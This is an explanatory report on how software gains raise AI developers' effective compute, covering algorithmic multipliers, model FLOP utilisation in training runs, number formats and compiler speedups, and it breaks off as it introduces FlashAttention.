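# Software efficiency gains and sudden jumps in effective compute

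## What is effective compute, and how can software raise it?

Effective compute is a single measure of the computing available to an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, counting software improvements as if they were extra hardware. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by running an enormous calculation over text, images and other data. Bigger calculations have generally produced more capable systems. A developer can run a bigger calculation by buying more chips. It can also get more out of the chips it has, either by making the same calculation run faster or by finding a method that reaches the same result with less calculation.

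A better program can run on chips that are already installed, whereas a new chip design helps only those who buy the new chips, which take time to manufacture. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI of how AI automation might affect the economy, assumes that hardware research improves only chips bought in the future, while software research also improves existing ones. A large software improvement could therefore raise a developer's effective compute the same week it is found, though using it to produce a more capable system might still take a long training run. This raises the question of whether software could cause a sudden jump in what AI systems can do.

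### From chips to effective compute

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's peak speed is the highest FLOP/s its maker states. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion) for roughly $30,000. Real programs run well below the peak because parts of the chip sit idle while numbers travel from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), or utilisation for short, is the share of the peak that useful work reaches. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

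Much of that share depends on two kinds of software, kernels and compilers. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions for the chip and arranges them for speed. The work starts with pre-training, the largest stage of training, which uses general data. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape and extend the model's abilities. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers.

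All of this fits into one identity:

effective compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × algorithmic multiplier

The first four factors multiply to the number of operations that the chips carry out. Epoch AI uses these factors to estimate the compute used to train published models. For example, the image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The algorithmic multiplier then converts real operations into "effective" ones. It is the number of operations needed with the methods of a chosen reference date to match one operation with today's methods. The multiplier therefore equals 1 at the reference date, and a figure for effective compute means little without that date.

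In the following invented example each factor changes in turn, and each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Factor | Operations carried out (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1,000 chips, 100 days, peak 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, utilisation 30%, multiplier 1 | – | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,000 chips | 2 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 150 days | 1.5 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
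| Chips with twice the peak | 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation 45% | 1.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Multiplier 3 | 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |

Effective compute rises 27-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of 4, longer training a factor of 1.5, and software a factor of 4.5. A developer limited to its original 1,000 chips and 100 days of training could still have achieved the 4.5-fold gain from software.

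### The compute-equivalent gain

Engineers can measure utilisation, but the algorithmic multiplier is harder to pin down because it depends on how much computing an older method would have needed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe how to make the comparison. A model is trained by the old method with an amount of computing C, none of it wasted, and its performance is recorded. The new technique is then applied to a model with the same C, and the better performance is recorded. The next step is to estimate C′, the computing the old method would need to reach that better performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C. If the old method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to do what the new one does with 10²⁴, the gain is 5.

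Epoch AI's Anson Ho (2026) illustrates this with a simple graph in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The vertical axis shows ability, and the horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale. Any one method gives a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the length of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. The shift means that the same ability takes less compute, or that the same compute produces more ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to measure both effects on real models.

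This picture simplifies by assuming that the old and new lines run parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead writes the gain as a function of compute, because the gain can vary with scale and separate gains need not multiply.

The gain also depends on which ability is plotted on the vertical axis. Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI post-trained on examples of people following instructions. The post-training used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. The gain exceeded 3,900 for following instructions and 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. InstructGPT therefore has no single multiplier, and multiplying a developer's whole stock of chips by 3,900 would give a meaningless figure.

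Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another case that the idea of effective compute describes poorly. The small model reaches a given ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to copy that model with much less compute but, as Ho points out, cannot get a more capable model by spending 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation. This is a serious limitation for the question of sudden jumps, because reproducing existing abilities with less compute is not the same as gaining new ones.

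### Running faster and needing less

Execution efficiency is how fast a fixed calculation runs on a given chip. Algorithmic efficiency is how little calculation a method needs to reach a given result. Counting operations distinguishes the two. If engineers rewrite a kernel so that the chip is idle less often, the same operations produce the same answer in less time, and the gain enters the identity through utilisation. A network design that learns as much from half the calculation reduces the operation count, so its gain enters through the algorithmic multiplier.

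In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted only operations. They found that the number needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. As they note, this figure excludes gains from better utilisation, better kernels and lower-precision arithmetic. The paper also shows that a figure in dollars can be very different. The operations needed to match a later classifier, ResNet-50, had fallen tenfold, while entrants in a public contest had cut the cost of training to that same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The larger factor reflects cheaper cloud computing, better chips and better utilisation as well as better algorithms.

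Execution efficiency has a ceiling because utilisation cannot pass 100%. A program at 40% utilisation can therefore become at most 2.5 times faster on the same chip in the same number format. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that this kind of work never stops, since the hardware keeps changing, but that it cannot sustain exponential growth of tenfold every couple of years. The algorithmic multiplier has no such ceiling by definition, though it may have limits in practice.

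Number formats don't fit clearly into either category. A chip handles short, coarse numbers faster than long, precise ones, so its maker states a higher peak for the coarser format. A developer who switches to a coarser format on the same chip performs the same operations a little less exactly, which may slightly change the result. The switch raises the peak in the identity, even though software made it possible. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

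### Training, inference and experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes between the computing a developer uses to create models, to run them, and to test research ideas. An efficiency gain in one of these uses does not necessarily carry over to the others.

A developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it freely, so more efficient training lowers the cost of making a more capable model. Inference costs money with every answer. OpenAI reported that new kernels written by its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut its serving costs by 20%. That saving let the same budget serve about 1.25 times as much use, but it did not make the model more capable or the next training run cheaper.

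Inference computing can partly substitute for training computing, because many models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. *GATE* assumes that, within bounds, between 10 and 100 times more inference computing can replace about 10 times more training computing. On that assumption, a tenfold cut in the computing needed for inference, if used entirely for longer reasoning, would be equivalent to roughly 3 to 10 times more training computing, and only on tasks where longer reasoning helps. Training and inference efficiency have sometimes improved at a similar pace anyway. In Hernandez and Brown's image task, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months and inference efficiency about every 15, though they had few data points for inference.

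The third use is running experiments. When OpenAI presented Hernandez and Brown's results, it pointed out that algorithmic gains let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, which speeds up later research much as extra chips would. The size of this effect depends on the kind of gain. A trick that speeds up only the serving of finished models doesn't help a researcher compare ways to train new ones.

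The meaning of "effective compute" varies between sources. Hernandez and Brown use it for training compute, measured by how much compute older methods would have needed. Tadepalli uses it for the research work that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, measured in the equivalent number of human researchers. A growth rate for one of these quantities is not an estimate of the growth rate for the other.

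### Counting one gain twice

The identity gives the right answer only if each improvement enters it once. Byrnes describes two ways in which that can go wrong.

Counting software work that only restores lost utilisation as algorithmic progress can overstate growth in effective compute. Suppose a company trains on 1,000 chips at 60% utilisation, then expands to 2,000 chips. Traffic between the chips becomes a bottleneck and utilisation drops to 40%, until engineers rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. The rewrite is a real 1.5-fold improvement, because without it each chip would deliver a third less. But useful output, measured as the equivalent number of chips running at peak performance, went from 600 to 800 and then to 1,200, and the doubled chip count explains all of that overall increase. Multiplying the twofold growth in hardware by 1.5-fold algorithmic progress would wrongly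 give a threefold increase. If the same thing happened every year for five years, the true growth would be 32-fold and the calculated growth 243-fold.

Byrnes's other case is a new chip that supports a lower-precision number format. Staff have to adapt the training method and the kernels before a model will learn properly with the coarser numbers. Once they do, the price of a given training run falls by a factor of, say, 1.3. The chip's stated peak speed includes the faster format, so anyone who tracks peak speed per dollar has already counted the gain as hardware progress. Counting it again as algorithmic progress overstates the total gain as 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7.

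The engineers' work mattered in both examples, because without it the hardware would have delivered less than its specified performance. One way to credit that work is to enter the larger cluster at its degraded output, which also gives 2 (800 ÷ 600 × 1.5). But crediting the engineers while also counting the hardware at full value counts the same gain twice.

Byrnes raises the issue because he suspects that double counting inflated an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that efficiency gains of many kinds amount to about fourfold a year. This is conjecture, since Byrnes cannot see Anthropic's accounts and says he has never trained a large language model. The arithmetic holds whether or not he is right about Amodei, so readers of any published rate of software progress can check whether the hardware figure beside it already includes the same gain.

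Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the operations those runs used by a 25-fold fall in the operations their image task needed. Any improvement in utilisation was counted only once, because they included it in the first figure and excluded it from the second. One weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the estimate uses progress on one image task to represent progress in AI generally.

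### The size of a jump

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single gain that would have taken a long time on the earlier trend. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress as well as the gain's size. A tenfold gain would be a jump in a field that improves by 5% a year, but it is a normal year's progress in a field that improves tenfold every year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies from ship sizes to explosives, therefore measures jumps by how many years ahead of the old trend the progress arrived.

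For a trend that multiplies by a fixed factor each year, the calculation is short. After t years the trend has multiplied by the yearly factor to the power t. Setting that equal to the gain and solving for t gives

years of trend = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the trend is a threefold gain each year, a tenfold gain is worth log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1 years of progress. OpenAI's 20% saving on serving costs, a factor of 1.25, would be worth about ten weeks on a trend of the same speed. Raising utilisation from 30% to 100%, which nobody achieves in a large training run, would be worth 1.1 years.

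The size of a jump is the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the last data point. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. By the same rule, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a jump, because the measure has only caught up with its earlier trend.

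How many years of progress the tenfold software gain represents also depends on the trend used for comparison. It equals 2.1 years of software progress, but effective compute also grows through hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that hardware and algorithms together raise effective compute in pre-training more than tenfold a year. At that rate, the software gain equals less than one year of progress.

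AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. These classes suit technologies with slow trends and long records. If the trend is a threefold gain each year, 10 years of progress is a gain of about 59,000-fold. A thousandfold improvement in software would equal 6.3 years of progress, too few to count as moderate. For AI, the number of years is therefore more informative than the label.

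## How much of a chip's peak speed does AI software use?

Published figures for large training runs mostly lie between 20% and 55% of the chips' peak speed, and averages over whole fleets of chips are lower. For a language model, engineers calculate this share, the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training a network takes about six operations per token for each parameter. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a parameter is one of the network's adjustable numbers. Running the token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

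### A worked example

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is enough for about 15.6 trillion tokens. In the main stage of training, 16,384 H100 chips each carried out about 400 trillion useful operations a second, compared with a peak of 989 trillion for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. That is an MFU of about 40%. Meta reports 41%, using unrounded figures.

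The whole budget takes 67 days of computing at that speed and would take 27 days at the stated peak, so perfect utilisation would have shortened the run by a factor of at most 2.5.

The practical limit is lower still, because even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of the stated peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data for safety, cites 794.5 trillion FLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve. Meta's run could have been about twice as fast if it had reached that limit.

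### Which operations count

Chips often calculate some intermediate results twice during training, because storing them would take too much memory. Hardware FLOP utilisation, an older measure than MFU, includes this repeated work, so unlike MFU it can rise without training going any faster (Nvidia, 2026). If a program repeats the whole first pass through the network, it does eight operations per parameter instead of six, and its hardware utilisation is a third higher than its MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%.

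The "GPU utilization" reading in standard monitoring software is a much weaker measure. It is the share of time in which at least one kernel is running, according to *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a customer guide from the cloud company CoreWeave. A chip that runs a tiny kernel all day can therefore have a high reading while doing very little arithmetic.

Even MFU depends on how operations are counted. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to others in the text, takes more operations per token as texts get longer. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes comparisons with later tokens, but a language model needs only the earlier ones. For this reason, Google's training library MaxText now counts half as many attention operations, according to its *Performance metrics* documentation. Late in Llama 3's training, Meta used texts of 131,072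 tokens. At that length, switching from the full count to the half count would lower MFU by more than a quarter with no change in speed.

### The memory limit

A chip has to read numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so at its 16-bit peak it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units waiting. This is the roofline limit, named after a model that Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009. For an H100 it is

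highest possible utilisation = operations per byte read ÷ 295, up to 100%

The limit is most severe when a model generates text. The model generates one token at a time for each user, and the chip reads every parameter for each token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each user, a multiplication and an addition. With a single user, that is one operation per byte, which limits utilisation to 0.3%. With 32 users at once, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it 32 times. That is 32 operations per byte, which raises the limit to 32 ÷ 295, or about 11%. Better code cannot get past this limit while the number of users served at once and the number format stay the same. Actual utilisation is lower because the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation.

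Memory speed also limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chips must read all of its parameters for each token. The parameters of Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, occupy 140 billion bytes and need at least two H100s, according to *MLSYSIM*. Two H100s take 21 milliseconds to read them, so no user can receive more than about 48 tokens a second. *Model FLOPs utilization*, a glossary entry by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore recommends judging text generation by the share of memory speed that a program uses.

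About 295 simultaneous users would be enough to lift the limit for Llama 2 70B, but mixture-of-experts models need many more. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With enough users to keep every expert in use, the chips read about 18 times as many parameters as any one token needs, so lifting the limit would take about 5,500 users.

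Training handles thousands of tokens at a time, so its large matrix multiplications do many operations for each number they read, and memory speed doesn't hold them back. The smaller steps between them, such as rescaling a list of numbers, do only a few operations per number read. In measurements of the language model BERT, which Nvidia cites from a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Even if the chip had run at peak speed during those multiplications, its overall utilisation would have been only 61%.

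### Other losses

Llama 3 405B is too large for one chip, so Meta split it across many, and chips that share a model have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that one common kind of exchange adds roughly 10–15% overhead on 64 chips. It also says that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make the job two to three times slower because the network becomes congested.

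Meta placed successive layers of the model on different groups of chips, which worked like an assembly line. At the start of each training step the later groups wait for their first work, and at the end the earlier groups run out. Meta's report gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

(P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where P is the number of groups, M is the number of small batches that pass through in a step, and V is the number of separate slices of the model that each group holds. With 4 groups, 8 small batches and one slice each, the ratio is 3 ÷ 8, or 38%. Giving each group two slices halves it. Adding chips can make the problem worse. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the total batch the same, each copy of the model had half as much data to work on, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

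Padding also wastes some arithmetic, because kernels divide matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured the extra operations on two generations of Nvidia chips. For large matrices, the average was 2–3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% when they were not. For small matrices, it could exceed 50%.

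Heat and power limits also slow the chips. The H100 reaches its stated peak only if its matrix units run at 1,830 MHz. During a long multiplication of large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz, which alone would limit utilisation to about 74%. Lower clock speeds probably account for most of the gap between the stated peak and the best speed anyone achieves.

MFU usually excludes time lost to failures, because engineers tend to measure it while a job is running. In 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to hardware. Automatic recovery still kept useful training above 90% of the elapsed time, so better reliability could have added at most about 11% to the run's output.

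### Nvidia's study of its own fleet

Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia started from an internal review of several of the company's large clusters. Training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, so the figure for the rest was unknown.

The team therefore estimated utilisation by multiplying two readings that are available on any recent Nvidia chip. One is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active, and the other is the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. This method requires no knowledge of the model. The team compared its estimates with the MFU that the training software had reported for 608 production jobs, which 26 users had run on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. Both measures averaged 25%.

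For some jobs, the reported MFU differed sharply from the figure based on hardware counters. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the fleet, while the counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing them to the experts, but the software's formula used the full 2,048 and counted about three times the actual number of operations. The corrected MFU was 18%. The counters also include padding and repeated work, which may be why their figure was higher than the corrected one.

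The correlation between the two measures was 0.53 across all 608 jobs and 0.78 after the team removed 82 jobs with faulty formulas. The team had found those faults by looking at jobs where the measures disagreed, so the second figure probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

Low utilisation sometimes had a trivial cause. A robotics group had left a debugging setting on in a run on 256 chips, and utilisation rose 2.5-fold when they removed it.

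All 608 jobs came from one research group, and many may have been untuned experiments, so the average is a poor guide to the largest runs at leading AI companies. A later, larger Nvidia survey found a similar pattern. Over 54.8 million chip-hours, general language-model training averaged 17.2% of peak speed, while the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. Bringing the average job up to the level of the best would roughly double the fleet's output without new chips.

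### Recent training runs

Individual runs differ widely, as the table shows. The oldest figure comes from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which calculated it from Meta's description of the first LLaMA model. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of Llama 3 405B on a cluster that Nvidia itself had tuned. The newest figure is from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The DeepSeek-V3 percentages are calculated from the 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Nvidia's Megatron Core software achieved.

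| Model | Chips | MFU | Peak counted as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 49% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 41% | 16-bit |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | 128 H100 | 56% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 405B, test (2025) | 576 to 2,304 H100 | 54% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 405B, test (2025) | 576 to 2,304 H100 | 43% | 8-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3, test (2026) | GB200 | 42% or 21% | 16-bit or 8-bit |
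| Beam (2026) | B300 | 21% | 16-bit |

Patel and Nishball's tests reached a higher MFU than Meta's run, partly because they used fewer chips and newer software. On a separate benchmark, software updates alone raised MFU from 34% to 54% during 2024.

Beam's 21% is a steady-state figure, which drops to 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models are harder to run efficiently. In DeepSeek-V3, a token's experts may sit on distant chips, and Nvidia estimates that the resulting traffic can take up to 60% of training time before engineers optimise it. The experts' matrices are also small, and matrix multiplication takes up less than half of the running time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70% in Llama 3 405B.

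The lowest figure comes from The Information, which cited a person who had seen an internal memo and reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had an MFU of around 11% on its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. The figure is hard to compare with the others without knowing how it was calculated.

MLPerf Training, a public contest, measures how long a system takes to train a set model to a target quality. It doesn't report MFU, but it shows how well chips work together. In the November 2026 round, Nvidia (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s. Going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin chips preserved more than 97% of the speed per chip. Much larger clusters lose more. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) that CoreWeave took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s in the June round. CoreWeave used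 eight times as many GB300s as Nvidia and trained about four times as fast, so each chip contributed about half as much, although the two entries may also have differed in software and settings.

### Number formats and the moving peak

An H100 has 132 processing units, each capable of 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, its peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so designers can fit more operations into each cycle. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to 1,978 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added 4-bit arithmetic with a peak four times its 16-bit peak. Nvidia reports that the improved Blackwell Ultra performs 50% more 4-bit operations per cycle than Blackwell, for a peak of 15,000 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia used Blackwell Ultra chips to produce the first MLPerf training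 results in a 4-bit format.

MFU is a share of the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format, so changing the format can lower MFU while raising speed. In Patel and Nishball's tests, a 16-bit run reached 534 trillion FLOP/s, or 54% of the 16-bit peak, while an 8-bit run was 1.6 times faster at 851 trillion but reached only 43% of the 8-bit peak. In Pedersen and colleagues' run on 6,144 GB200s, switching from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers only left the speed about the same but raised MFU, because the speed was then compared with a lower peak.

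Real gains from lower precision are somewhat smaller than the stated peak speeds suggest. For large matrices on the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured 4-bit multiplication at about 3.4 times the 16-bit speed, while the specification implies 4 times.

Shorter numbers also let a memory-limited chip run faster. With 8-bit parameters and arithmetic, a chip generating text for 32 users is still limited to 11% of its peak speed, but that peak is twice as high, so it can generate tokens twice as fast.

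A program running at 40% of a chip's 16-bit peak can speed up by more than 2.5 times if it also switches to a lower-precision number format. On a chip with 4-bit arithmetic, the theoretical maximum is 10 times. To get near it, developers would have to use 4-bit numbers for nearly all the arithmetic without harming the model. Older chips such as the H100 lack 4-bit circuits.

### Full utilisation and unnecessary work

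MFU counts every operation in a model's design as useful, even if a better design could do without it. A network with twice as many parameters as it needs could run at 100% utilisation even though half its arithmetic is unnecessary.

Conversely, a design that uses chips less fully can be cheaper overall. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, recent mixture-of-experts models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as conventional models of the same quality, despite their lower utilisation. Comparisons between designs therefore need to include both the operations saved and the utilisation lost. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts designs. One with fewer active parameters was ahead for most of training when the researchers counted operations, but the comparison changed when they divided the operations by measured MFU to get the chip time each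 design used.

Reducing the number of operations can also save far more than raising utilisation can. In September 2026, the start-up Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had used about 50 times fewer operations to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading openly available model, at predicting unseen text. If both models ran equally well on their chips, their MFU would be the same despite this saving.

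## How much faster can the same computation be made to run?

An untuned program can run tens of thousands of times slower than its hardware allows, while a well-tuned AI training run could run only about twice as fast. The best-known measurement of the larger gap is in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, using seven versions of a program. All seven perform the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so they differ only in execution efficiency.

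| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Total gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1 | 0.0006% |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 | 0.03% |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8 | 366 | 0.24% |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 | 4.3% |
| Automatic vector instructions | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 | 15% |
| Hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 | 40% |

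Moving from Python to Java and then to C changes only the programming language. Python uses an interpreter, which decodes each instruction every time it runs, and here the same few instructions run billions of times. Java translates the code into machine instructions while the program runs. A C compiler does this beforehand, so it can spend longer optimizing the result.

The plain C version uses a single core. Splitting its loops among all 18 cores made it only 7.8 times faster, probably because the cores spend much of their time waiting for memory. The divide-and-conquer version cuts the matrices into blocks small enough for the cache, a small, fast memory close to the core, and does as much work as it can on each block before fetching another. This made the program another 18 times faster. The last two versions use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.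 The program became 3.5 times faster when the compiler inserted these instructions, and another 2.7 times faster when the programmers chose them by hand.

The final version took under half a second instead of seven hours. It ran at 40% of the computer's peak speed, so further optimization could have made it at most 2.5 times faster on that machine.

*Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three of the paper's authors, explains why so much ordinary software is slow. Chips used to improve so quickly that programmers could save their own time rather than the machine's. They often adapted a general program to a narrow job, such as using software that recognises many spoken words just to tell "yes" from "no". If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as custom code, a program that stacks twenty of them runs at 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the possible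 speed.

AI developers start from a much better position because their Python code runs the heavy arithmetic in library kernels that specialists have already tuned. In *GEMM the new Gem*, Ma, Hanindhito and colleagues timed a matrix multiplication on a 64-core processor. Simple C code on one core took 479 seconds, while Python code that called PyTorch, a widely used AI library, took 0.05 seconds.

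They also compared a simple kernel with Nvidia's own library on an A100 chip. With both using 32-bit numbers, the library was 3.6 times as fast and issued about a sixteenth as many instructions to load data. It reached 19.0 trillion FLOP/s on a chip whose peak for that format is 19.5 trillion, so further tuning could gain almost nothing. Switching to 16-bit numbers and the chip's dedicated matrix units made the library 52 times as fast as the simple kernel, but most of that gain came from lower-precision arithmetic and circuits that the simple kernel did not use.

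### Proebsting's law

General-purpose compilers have sped programs up much more slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, half in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that turning on a compiler's optimisations makes a program about four times faster, and that these optimisations represent 36 years of research, which works out to two doublings in 36 years.

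In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) tested compiler optimisation on a workstation with 17 standard benchmark programs. Optimisation made the eight programs that mainly handle whole numbers 3.3 times faster on average, and the nine scientific programs 8.1 times faster, with individual results for the scientific programs from 3.5 to 17.3. Over the 45 years since 1955, when Scott dates the start of compiler research, these gains come to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

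Scott's method may understate the progress somewhat, because his compiler still produced fairly good code with its optimisations off. A 2022 blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law*, avoids this problem by comparing the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, on a library for processing 3D models. The newer version took about twice as long to compile the library and produced code that was typically 10–20% faster, whereas Proebsting's law would predict about 50%. A few routines became slightly slower. The test was informal, and the library's programmers had already tuned its code by hand, so a better compiler had less to improve.

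A 60,000-fold gain on one program is compatible with compilers that improve by a few percent a year. An ordinary compiler mostly keeps the programmer's structure, including loop order and data layout, and optimises the instructions within it. Much of the gain in Leiserson and colleagues' example came from changing that structure. A compiler can safely do this only if it can establish that the results will still be correct, which is difficult for general code.

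Matrix multiplication is regular enough for compilers to speed it up automatically. Ma and colleagues gave the same simple C loops to several compilers. Raising the optimisation level of gcc, a common compiler, from low to high made the program 1.8 times faster. A version of LLVM that analyses and reorders whole groups of loops made it 53 times faster than with gcc's low setting, still on one core. The organisers of SPEC, a standard suite of computer benchmarks, included a matrix multiplication in 1989 but dropped it from the 1992 suite because the scores depended so heavily on the compiler.

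### What compilers for AI do

Compilers that restructure programs are well suited to neural networks, which repeat a few regular operations on large blocks of numbers whose sizes are often known before the program runs. Google's XLA and PyTorch's TorchInductor are two compilers built for neural networks.

One of the main techniques is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a network adds a constant to a long list of numbers, multiplies the results by another constant and then sets the negative ones to zero. Three separate kernels would each read the list from memory and write it back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations and writes the result once, which cuts memory traffic to a third. Since memory speed limits such simple operations, the fused kernel can run up to three times faster.

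Compilers also choose tile sizes. To multiply large matrices, a chip works on small square tiles that fit in its fast local memory. With 128-by-128 tiles, it can use each loaded number 128 times before discarding it. Larger tiles need fewer loads, but they may not fit in local memory, or there may be too few of them to occupy the whole chip. The best size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices. Many compilers time several sizes and keep the fastest.

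Overlapping memory transfers with arithmetic can also save time. If loading a tile takes 6 microseconds and the arithmetic on it takes 10, doing one after the other takes 16 microseconds per tile. Loading the next tile during the arithmetic cuts this to 10. A good schedule does this without filling the local memory.

The gains on real models are modest compared with those from rewriting a neglected program. In 2024 PyTorch's developers reported tests of TorchInductor on more than 180 models, using an A100 GPU. On average it made training 1.4 times faster and inference 2.3 times faster than running the operations one by one.

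### FlashAttention

Compilers can miss a restructuring that depends on a mathematical trick. The main example in AI is FlashAttention, a kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022.

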